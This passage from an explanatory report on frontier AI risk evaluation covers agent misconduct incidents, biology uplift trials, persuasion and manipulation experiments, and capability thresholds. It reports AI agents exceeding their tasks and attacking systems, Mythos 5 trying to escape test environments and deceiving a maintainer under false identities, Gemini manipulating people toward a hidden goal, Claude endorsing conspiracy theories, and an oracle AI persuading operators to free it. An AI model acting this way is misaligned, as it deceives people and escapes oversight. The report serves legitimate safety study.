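Some people see these incidents mainly as failures of testing. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* calls Anthropic's cases a problem in the "evaluation supply chain", because the same outside company had built all four exercises. Claude was not told in any of them which systems it was allowed to attack. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, and AISI gave them open internet access without real-time monitoring for misconduct. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly suggested that the task had no permitted solution.

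These faults let the agents misbehave, but they don't fully explain why they did. OpenAI's instructions were clear about which flaw to use, and OpenAI describes the models' actions as misaligned with their tasks. Some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the information they needed to solve the task properly.

Anthropic's replays test the two explanations more directly because they put different models in the same faulty situation. In replays from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 held back about 23% of the time and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 always did, so the model clearly mattered there. But in a replay of the internal research model's run, Opus 5 almost never held back, while Mythos 5 held back 38% of the time. Which model is safer therefore depends on the situation. The replays cover only one turn and begin with another model's earlier actions, so they are weak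 evidence about what a model would do from the start.

Outsiders have not yet had enough access to find out why a model behaves this way. According to The Decoder, METR argues that investigators need to run the models involved and search their training data for similar conduct. The investigators could do neither at OpenAI. Anthropic has agreed to give METR wide access for at least eight weeks.

It is also unclear how much of this conduct would appear in ordinary use. Anthropic thinks it unlikely when nobody tells Claude to carry out an attack, and reports that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. But when Anthropic tested whether models would try to leave the test environment, Mythos 5 tried in 59% of runs, and the tasks were ordinary programming and data work unrelated to hacking.

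## Biology: exam scores and work at the bench

The agents that broke into companies could reach their targets through a computer. Biological harm also takes physical work, because someone has to obtain materials, run experiments and notice when they go wrong. A language model usually influences that work through a person. To judge the danger, evaluators need to know how much more people can do with a model than without it, but most tests examine the model alone.

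### An exam in practical virology

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published in 2025, is the best-known exam of this kind. They developed its 322 questions with 57 expert virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. The questions are about practical laboratory work, especially working out why an experiment failed, and many include images. SecureBio chose methods that could be used in medicine or misused, but left out openly hazardous material.

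OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the test, compared with 22.1% for expert virologists answering questions in their own fields. A question counts as correct only if the answer includes every true statement on a list and no false ones. This rule makes all the scores look low and the gap look wide. If each question had seven statements and the test-taker judged each one independently, a score of 43.8% would require judging 89% of the statements correctly, and a score of 22.1% would require 81%. In that case, o3 would have made a little over half as many mistakes as the experts, even though its score was twice as high.

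In April 2026 a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the exam, higher than every expert who had taken it and every other model SecureBio had tested. SecureBio released a revised version of the exam, with 279 questions, in July. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores of 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the 107 questions that need no images. GLM-5.2 came first with 56.4%, while experts scored 21.1%. The two sets of questions differ, so these results do not show that GLM-5.2 knows more virology than GPT-5.5.

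All 13 models also beat the human expert score of 31% on a related exam about pathogens of biosecurity concern, scoring between 48.3% and 61%. When every model in a comparison scores above expert level, that level no longer helps evaluators decide which models need stronger safeguards. Epoch AI found that most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk had quickly become saturated, with models scoring close to the maximum. The VCT was an exception at the time and still has room for higher scores.

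### 153 novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether this kind of knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, about half of them from biological fields. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Everyone could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

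The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on five tasks that resemble steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. These included o3, which had outscored virologists on the VCT.

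Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). Neither this difference nor any of those on individual tasks was statistically significant. The largest apparent benefit was in growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

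Completion rates for whole tasks miss partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them. AI may therefore have helped people start and get further, even though few finished. With more than eight weeks, that progress might have led to a completed project, but the trial can't show whether it would have.

### Why the trial could miss a moderate effect

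The trial had too few completions to detect a moderate benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence, but only nine of the 153 participants did.

If AI doubled the odds of finishing, the completion rate would rise from 6.6% to about 12%, or from five people to nine or ten in a group of this size. Chance differences in how a few people performed could hide an effect that small. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The ratio of the two completion rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

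Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model to get a more precise estimate. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The upper limit is the same as before by coincidence. The probability that AI helps at all was 85.5% under this model. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the analysis they had registered in advance.

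A gain of this size could compound over several tasks, but there is no sign of this in the data. If three tasks each had a 40% chance of success, a person would complete all three 6.4% of the time. Multiplying each chance by 1.42 would raise that to 18%, almost three times as high. For the core sequence, however, the same model gives an estimated improvement of only 1.32 times.

The trial is more informative about very large effects. If AI had made novices five times as likely to finish, about 25 people in the AI group would have completed the sequence instead of four. An effect that large is very unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

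### Skill, materials and bad advice

People often attribute the gap between the VCT and the laboratory to tacit knowledge, practical skill gained by doing and watching. Some of the evidence supports this. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Over the eight weeks, people with AI came to think it less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

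Growing cells, however, depends heavily on tacit knowledge, and over half of the internet group managed it, far more than the researchers had expected. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience does little to prevent it. The result for growing cells supports them, but the small number of people who completed all the core tasks suggests that something other than a lack of tacit knowledge held the novices back.

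One obstacle was that the models frequently gave incorrect answers, according to *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), which analysed the participants' conversations for SecureBio and RAND. In one comparison, a mid-2025 model recommended the wrong materials and method, while a 2026 model got both right. Hong and colleagues had seen the same problem in the DNA assembly task, where the AI group requested materials sooner than the internet group but was about as likely to request the right ones.

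If bad advice was a large part of the problem, newer models could fix that part by giving better advice, even if novices were no more skilled. The 2025 trial would then be a poor guide to what people can do with 2026 models. But better answers don't guarantee success, because a novice still has to ask the right question and carry out the advice. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work, and people who used the models more did no better at growing cells.

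An attacker also needs materials, which the trial supplied. Someone starting from nothing would have to set up a laboratory, obtain restricted materials without attracting attention, and combine separate tasks into one project. The 5% to 7% who finished therefore probably did better than they would have outside the trial.

CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an attacker's resources to the rungs of a ladder. AI can add rungs such as information or help with planning, but an attacker who lacks other rungs still can't reach the top. The same model can therefore be of little use to one person and dangerous in the hands of another who already has everything else.

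### Larger effects on paper

AI makes a much bigger difference when people do the whole task on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of problems relevant to biosecurity, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. On three of the four sets where the comparison was possible, they also beat experts who had only the internet.

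CSIS cites a study in which non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan. If 10% of people succeed without AI, 4.7 times the odds means that 34% succeed with it, or 3.4 times as many. The effect is still well above the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for physical work. The studies used different tasks, people and models, so the gap between their results only roughly indicates how much laboratory work reduces the benefit of AI.

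Before releasing its model Beam, Reflection AI ran a planning trial with two open-weight models from 2026, Beam and Kimi K3. Twenty people without a scientific education, ten per model, had five hours to write a plan for a laboratory project. Experts had set the marking criteria, but nobody tried the plans in a laboratory. Seventeen of the 20 participants scored zero. The average was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but most of that difference comes from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. The other nine averaged about 1.

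Reflection AI concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't establish this. The many scores of zero do suggest that novices struggle to produce a good plan in five hours, even with recent models. Reflection AI has begun laboratory trials for more capable models, but no results from laboratory trials of 2026 models appear to have been published yet.

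### Experts, robots and design tools

Trained biologists already have many of the skills that Hong's participants lacked, such as asking precise questions and recognising a wrong answer. Suppose a project depends on five pieces of advice, each of which is right 70% of the time. A novice who follows all of it will get five correct answers in 17% of cases. An expert who catches and corrects half of the errors will get them in 44%. If the model's accuracy rises to 90%, these figures become 59% and 77%. The expert still does better, but the novice gains more from the improvement.

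Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When they gave the model a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished study. The model usually refused to give practical details on sensitive subjects but would discuss the general direction of research. SecureBio thinks this probably limits how much the model helps novices, but people who already know the practical side could still benefit. These findings are expert impressions without a control group, and the published laboratory trials have concentrated on novices, so nobody knows how much experts benefit.

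Anthropic announced in September 2026 that it had blocked several attempts to use its models by people who may have wanted to turn pathogens into weapons. Some of the requests appear to have come from state laboratories, according to a Greek summary on enikos.gr of a *New York Times* analysis. Some experts may therefore already be seeking this kind of help. The attempts are evidence of who asks, but they do not show how much the models would have contributed.

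Automated laboratories reduce the need for manual skill, so an AI system can influence physical work without relying on a novice's technique. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for agents doing biological work, OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote instructions that a laboratory robot used to join pieces of DNA. OpenAI's GPT-5 has also planned protein-production experiments in the automated laboratory of Ginkgo, a biotechnology company.

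People still have to own, supply and maintain the machines in an automated laboratory. A company that runs experiments for customers can check who they are and what they have ordered. Automation may therefore make an attempt more likely to succeed while making access harder, though someone who owned the equipment would not face the company's checks.

Biological design tools shorten the chain in another way. These AI models, trained on biological data such as DNA, can propose new sequences instead of explaining existing knowledge. In August 2026 researchers reported using such models to generate thousands of candidate genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300, and 16 worked. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* attributes the work to Stanford University and the Arc Institute.

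About 95% of the designs the team tested failed, which mattered little because it could make and test hundreds. But the project needed expert researchers, specially trained models and extensive laboratory work, so CSIS doubts that a novice could soon do something similar. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, also thinks today's chatbots have a relatively limited effect on biological risk, but that this could change as models built for biological research improve.

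The VCT can't measure this danger, because a tool that produces DNA sequences doesn't answer exam questions. A fairly small specialised model may be better at design than a general model with a high VCT score. General models can also operate these tools for people who don't know how to use them. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5's ability to do this, but the model refused so often that the results were hard to interpret. Some refusals contained part of the answer, so counting refusals can overstate how well a model's safeguards work.

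### Anthropic's two levels

Anthropic sorts the chemical and biological abilities of its models into two levels. A model at CB-1 could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make, obtain and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and Anthropic mainly assesses whether a model could replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed them up.

In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, though it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The CB-1 classification is precautionary and does not mean that a novice has succeeded with the model's help, so it is compatible with the 2025 trial's result.

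Anthropic's automated tests are now saturated, so a higher score barely helps to decide whether a model has reached CB-2, and the company has to rely more on human trials, expert judgement and comparisons between models. In July Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5, and gave it the same protections as an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Such comparisons save time, but any error in the judgement about Mythos 5 carries over to Opus 5.

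Reflection AI also relied on comparison, rating Beam's biological risk as "Limited" partly because similar open-weight models were already available. This is a reasonable way to estimate how much risk one release adds. But if every developer uses it, many small increases in risk could add up to a large one, even though no single release appears to matter.

MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, wants the company to develop new CB-2 tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments. The newest automated CB-2 test it could find, a task about designing RNA sequences, dated from May. More trials with people would help, but the CB-2 level is particularly hard to test because few people have the relevant expertise and, as METR found at Anthropic, it is hard to measure how much AI speeds up research.

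Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 in two forms in September. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), both are the same model, but Claude Fable 5.1, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test with the safeguards switched off would give the same result for both, although the public can get much less help with dangerous tasks from Fable.

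### Measuring a person and a system together

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose making "harmful capability uplift" a standard measure of risk. They define it as the increase in a person's ability to cause harm with an AI system, beyond what existing tools already allow. Researchers would test three conditions on the same task: people with ordinary tools such as a search engine, the AI system alone, and people working with the system. The main measure is:

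U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

A value of 1 means that AI made no difference. A second ratio, S, is the performance of people with AI divided by the performance of people alone or AI alone, whichever is better. S is above 1 when people and AI achieve more together than either does alone.

For example, suppose novices score 10% alone, the system scores 50% alone, and novices with the system score 42%. U is then 4.2, a large uplift, but S is only 0.84, because novices with the system score lower than the system alone. Zhang found this pattern on many of the computer tasks. In such cases, uplift could rise further just by people learning to use the system better.

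Vaccaro and colleagues also list earlier trials, most of which asked people for written plans or answers.

| Trial | Participants | U |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack | 15 teams | 0.94, not significant |
| OpenAI, research tasks | 100 people | 1.15, not significant |
| Anthropic, written plans with Claude Sonnet 4 | not stated | 1.7, not significant |
| Anthropic, written plans with Claude Opus 4 | not stated | 2.5, significant |
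| Anthropic, virus task with Claude Opus 4.5 | not stated | 1.97 |

The higher values come from newer models, but the trials also differ in their tasks, participants and marking. These differences can change U a lot, even for the same model. Anthropic's trials of written plans gave a U of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it was released and 1.5 a few months later.

U is also a poor guide to danger without the underlying success rates. If AI raises success from 1% to 5%, U is 5 and four more people in every 100 succeed. If it raises success from 40% to 80%, U is only 2, but 40 more in every 100 succeed. If nobody succeeds without AI and at least one person succeeds with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite U as a warning that the system makes a new kind of harm possible, but in a small trial one lucky participant could produce that result.

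Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that trials have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that would be a safety concern, and give a U of 5 as an example. The required sample size depends heavily on the uplift chosen. The approximate figures below assume that 6.6% of people succeed without AI, as in Hong's trial, and that researchers use a one-sided test at the 5% level.

| Uplift the trial should detect | People needed in each group |
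|---|---|
| 5 times | 45 |
| 2 times | 440 |
| 1.5 times | 1,500 |

Hong's groups of 76 and 77 were large enough for the first row and far too small for the others. Under the proposal, researchers also could not call a model safe just because a trial found no statistically significant uplift. They would have to set a limit in advance and show that the uplift is below it. If that limit were a doubling, Hong's trial would not have passed, because its interval extends to 2.62.

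Large trials take too long to repeat for every model, so Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to estimate how benchmark scores relate to uplift, then predicting a new model's uplift from its scores. Developers would run a new human trial when the prediction crossed a threshold, and occasionally as a check. This would directly test the benchmarks' predictive validity, but there are too few comparable trials to estimate the relationship well, and hardly any involve physical work. Any estimate would also rely on data from older models, since two new models came out during the eight weeks of Hong's trial, and the results appeared six months after it ended.

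## Persuasion: from a changed mind to a changed outcome

A system that persuades people can gain votes, money or access they would not otherwise have given, by changing what they want or believe. This differs from helping someone with an experiment, where the person already wants the result. Researchers have tested persuasion in conversations with tens of thousands of people, but it is harder to work out what a changed survey answer means for an election, a fraud or an attack.

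### Measuring a change of mind

In a typical experiment, people rate from 0 to 100 how far they agree with a statement about government policy. Researchers randomly assign some of them to a conversation with an AI model that argues for the statement, and others to a control group that chats about something neutral or has no conversation. Everyone then rates the statement again, and the persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average second ratings. An effect of 10 points could mean that everyone moved 10 points, or that one person in five moved 50 and the others stayed where they were, so it does not mean that 10% of people changed sides.

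Cheaper tests are worse guides to how well a model persuades people. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), AI models tried to change the opinion of another model, o4-mini, which played a voter. Nearly all of them succeeded more than half of the time, but we can't assume the result holds for people until someone checks that they respond as o4-mini does. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) says that OpenAI's assessment of o1, a model from 2024, relied mainly on raters' opinions of how persuasive the model's messages were. Such opinions rarely match a message's measured effect.

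### What makes a model persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*) reports the largest set of experiments so far, which tested 19 models on 76,977 UK adults across 707 political issues. Conversations averaged nine minutes. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o shifted opinions by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok 3 by about 9. A conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

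The team also varied the models and their instructions to see what raised the effect.

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o, thought to be the same size | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 possible replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the individual user | 0.4 |

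Personalisation made the least difference, although many people had feared it most. To pick replies, researchers trained a second model to predict which one would persuade. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. People can run a model of that size on their own computers, so limits on the largest models would not stop a determined group from using persuasive AI.

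The gains in persuasion came with a loss of accuracy. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of all the models' claims as accurate. For the March version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62% when it was told to use facts and 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions shifted opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start, and about 30% of their claims were inaccurate.

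The false claims do not seem to be why people were persuaded. When the team told one model to make things up, the model made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of checkable claims did predict persuasion, with each extra claim adding about 0.3 points. One plausible explanation is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of true ones. If so, a developer could make a model more honest without making it much less persuasive.

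### Against debaters and canvassers

These experiments did not show whether AI persuades better than skilled people do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, with four experiments and 6,923 participants. Participants chatted by text with a partner without being told whether it was a person or an AI. The first three experiments measured their opinions on ten policy issues.

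| Persuaders | Number | Effect in points | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a tool that showed how much each of their conversations had shifted opinion and what the AI would have written instead. They improved by about one point, which could be due to chance. The last row of the table comes from a separate analysis, in which AI had led the debaters by 6.0 points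 before coaching.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed and volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and pace, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

The rules of the experiment contributed to this gap. Nobody could paste text, and the human persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply, so they could not use prepared answers. The participants were also strangers to their partners. A friend, a doctor or a good salesperson might do better than any of the groups in the table. AI may lose much of its lead in a phone call because speech limits how fast anyone can deliver facts. The result is strong evidence about text chat, where people already talk to AI systems, and much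 weaker evidence about other settings.

In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, the researchers gave each participant a £1 bonus after the conversation and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

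When participants received a new £1 about four and a half months later, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to what they gave. This doesn't matter to someone who needs to persuade the other person only once, such as to get a donation, a password or a signature.

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found little sign that an AI's effect on people's opinions predicts its effect on their actions. They asked 14,779 people in the UK to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The combinations of model and instructions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the effect on opinions and the effect on signing was 0.05 across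 15 combinations in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second.

With so few combinations to compare, a moderate correlation could have gone unnoticed. But the results for individual strategies also suggest that the best ways to change opinions aren't always the best ways to get people to act. Giving people facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions, but it produced the fewest signatures of the eight strategies, adding 16.2 points compared with 23.7 for a mixture of all the techniques. A developer who ranked models by their effect on opinions could therefore misjudge which one is best at getting people to act.

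The experiment changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. Harms that need only a few people to act, such as political violence, may therefore depend more on pushing sympathisers to act than on converting opponents. But signing a petition takes only a minute, so the experiment is weak evidence about acts that involve serious risk or sacrifice.

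### From one conversation to an election

To change an election, a campaign first has to reach voters and hold their attention. The steps multiply:

people persuaded = people reached × share who engage × effect × share that lasts

Chen and colleagues measured each part for a chatbot that argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees charged to state residents. They bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to chat. When they offered $1 for taking part, 8,253 people saw the advertisement and 73 wrote at least two messages. In a separate survey experiment, the chatbot raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points, and about 5 points remained after five weeks. This effect is the change in the share of people who support the policy, so it can go straight into the formula. For an advertisement that reached half of all American adults, the calculation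 is:

| Step | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| See the advertisement | | 130 million |
| Write at least two messages | 0.88% | 1.15 million |
| Support the policy because of the chat | 13% | 150,000 |
| Still do so after five weeks | 38% | 57,000 |

If only 14% of the effect lasted, as in the ten-month follow-up of the debating experiments, about 21,000 people would remain. More than 99% of the audience drops out at the second step, so a campaign would gain as much from doubling the number of people who agree to chat as from doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness.

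Chen and colleagues estimated that the chatbot cost $48 to $74 per person persuaded, depending on how they recruited people, compared with $100 for ordinary video advertisements. The $74 figure is the cost per conversation with unpaid recruitment on Meta, $3.68, divided by the lasting effect of 5%.

The comparison cuts the advertisements' effect by 99% to estimate how much would survive in real life, but makes no reduction for the chatbot. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would survive. The median answer was 14%, but they used the lowest, 1%. With the median answer, the advertisements would cost about $7 per person persuaded. Applying the same 14% to the chatbot would raise its cost to between $340 and $530. A conversation that people choose to have probably loses less of its effect than a video they have to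 sit through, but nobody knows how much less. On these figures, it is unclear whether the chatbot was cheaper than ordinary campaigning.

The chatbots in this study were also weaker than they could have been. They wrote only about 50 to 55 words per message, close to the length at which the AI in the debating experiments no longer outperformed people. Longer messages might persuade more of those who read them, but they also require more attention from people who are not paid to read them.

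Sceptics mainly argue that the experiments differ from real campaigns. Researchers paid participants to read and reply for about ten minutes, but few people would choose to spend that time arguing about policy with a chatbot. Participants also heard from only one side. In a real campaign, opponents can use AI too, and if both sides send equally good chatbots to the same voters, much of the effect may cancel out.

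Scarce attention is less of an obstacle for a company whose chatbot people already use. Suppose 100 million people use a service and 5% of them discuss a political issue with it. The company would have 5 million conversations without any advertising, and at the rates in the table, about 250,000 people would still hold a changed view five weeks later. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers of persuasive systems could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to the models.

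### When one person is enough

Elections are a hard target because a campaign has to persuade thousands of people. An attacker may need only one employee to share a password, or one official to approve a payment. If an AI system wrote to 50 employees and each had an independent 3% chance of complying, the chance that at least one would comply would be 78% (1 minus 0.97 to the power of 50). The same success rate among 50 voters would change about one or two votes on average.

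An average effect is of little use for judging such cases because it combines people who did not move with people who changed their minds completely, and the attacker needs only the second group. In the debating experiments, 48% of those who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. That measure is closer to what an attacker cares about, though it concerns opinions that people could change without giving anything up.

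People in important positions may also be harder to persuade than paid volunteers. They have procedures to follow and colleagues to consult, and they may have been trained to recognize fraud. The maintainer whom Mythos 5 pressed under several false identities still refused its code. No published experiment has tested whether AI can persuade officials or engineers making decisions that matter, and such an experiment would be difficult to run ethically. One well-placed person can matter more than a million voters, but nobody has measured how often AI could persuade such a person.

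### Manipulation

Not all of this influence is objectionable, since giving someone true and relevant facts respects their ability to decide. Manipulation gets around a person's reasoning, for example by exploiting fear or creating false urgency. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested manipulation on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Some participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. Its instructions were to use manipulative techniques in some conversations and not to deceive people in the others. A control group read cards that favoured one option. Afterwards, participants could commit part of a bonus to their choice, for instance by investing it.

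In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained a manipulative technique when the model had instructions to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when it had only the goal. Both versions changed opinions more than the cards did, but their effects did not differ significantly. Counting manipulative replies would have made the instructed version look more than three times as dangerous as the other, although people were about equally likely to change their minds with either.

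Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, since people were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations that included them. People were more likely to adopt it when the model disparaged other groups. These are correlations, though, and the model may have appealed to fear when a person was already resisting, which would make the technique look less effective than it was. Another AI model identified the techniques. It agreed with human judgements 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so the two rates are approximate.

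The effects also varied by subject and country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health, where in one comparison a version of it did worse than the cards. Results from India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. A single manipulation score for a model would hide most of this variation. Google DeepMind used early results from this work in its safety-framework report on Gemini 3 Pro.

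### People who ask to be told what to do

In all of these experiments, the model was given a position to argue for. People can also hand over decisions to a system that nobody has told to persuade them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic partners, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for cases that could give a person false beliefs, and for cases where a person left moral judgements or deeply personal decisions to the model.

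The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's beliefs, which appeared in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. If the true rate were one in 2,000, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 50,000 such conversations each day. Problems were more common in conversations about relationships, lifestyle or health than in those about technical subjects.

In some conversations, people repeatedly asked Claude what to write to a romantic partner. Claude gave them the exact words, the emojis and the number of hours to wait before replying, and they appeared to send its messages unchanged. Some later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Others came to believe conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, and acted on them.

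Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because they could see the conversations but not what people did next. The cases of regret are evidence that some harm occurred, but they don't establish how often it did. Among conversations that users chose to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed over that time.

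Users gave these conversations better ratings than average. A company that trained its models on such ratings could unintentionally make the models more likely to take over people's decisions. A persuasion test would not detect the problem, because the model isn't arguing for a position and the user is pleased with the answer.

### Systems that only answer questions

The idea that a system could affect the world through people who follow its advice predates today's chatbots. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed an "Oracle AI", a highly capable system that acts only by answering questions. Such a system could not move money or operate machines itself. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted system but would still be potentially dangerous.

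The argument starts from the premise that people would build such a system to get answers they cannot work out themselves. They will then act on some of those answers without being able to foresee all the consequences. If the system has any aim besides answering well, it could choose answers based on what people will do with them. A plan for a factory or an economic policy might serve that aim in a way its readers miss. The system could also try to persuade its operators to release it.

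One precaution in the 2012 paper is to reset the system after each answer, so that it cannot learn about its operators and use that knowledge to influence them. But many assistants now keep a memory of their users, and some of the conversations about romantic messages ran to more than 100 exchanges.

Bostrom later suggested, in *Superintelligence* (2014), asking several differently built systems the same question and comparing their answers. This works less well if the systems make the same mistakes. If three systems each give a bad answer 10% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong once in 1,000 questions. If they always fail on the same questions, all three will be wrong once in ten, and the user will learn nothing from their agreement. Systems that learn from much the same text could well make the same mistakes.

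The hidden aim is the weakest point when the argument is applied to present systems. None of the persuasion experiments looked for one, because the researchers supplied the goal. A model that has learned to please people could produce the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied without having a hidden aim. The evidence does support the other half of the argument, that people act on answers they have not checked. In the debating experiments, participants mostly could not tell when their partner's claims were inaccurate, and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

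Bostrom also noted that even an untrustworthy system can be useful for problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as proving a theorem. Someone who asks whether a relative is abusive, or what to say to a partner, has no comparable way to check the answer.

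## How safety frameworks and law turn measurements into decisions

Developers' safety frameworks set out what to do when a model becomes dangerously good at something. OpenAI's framework has rules for biology and hacking, but none for persuasion. METR proposed the idea of such frameworks in 2023 and later counted twelve examples, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

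### Thresholds for capability

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The framework covers three areas, each with two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing danger, and OpenAI must have strong safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of danger, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it.

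| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic training meaningful help to create known threats | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human help once connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
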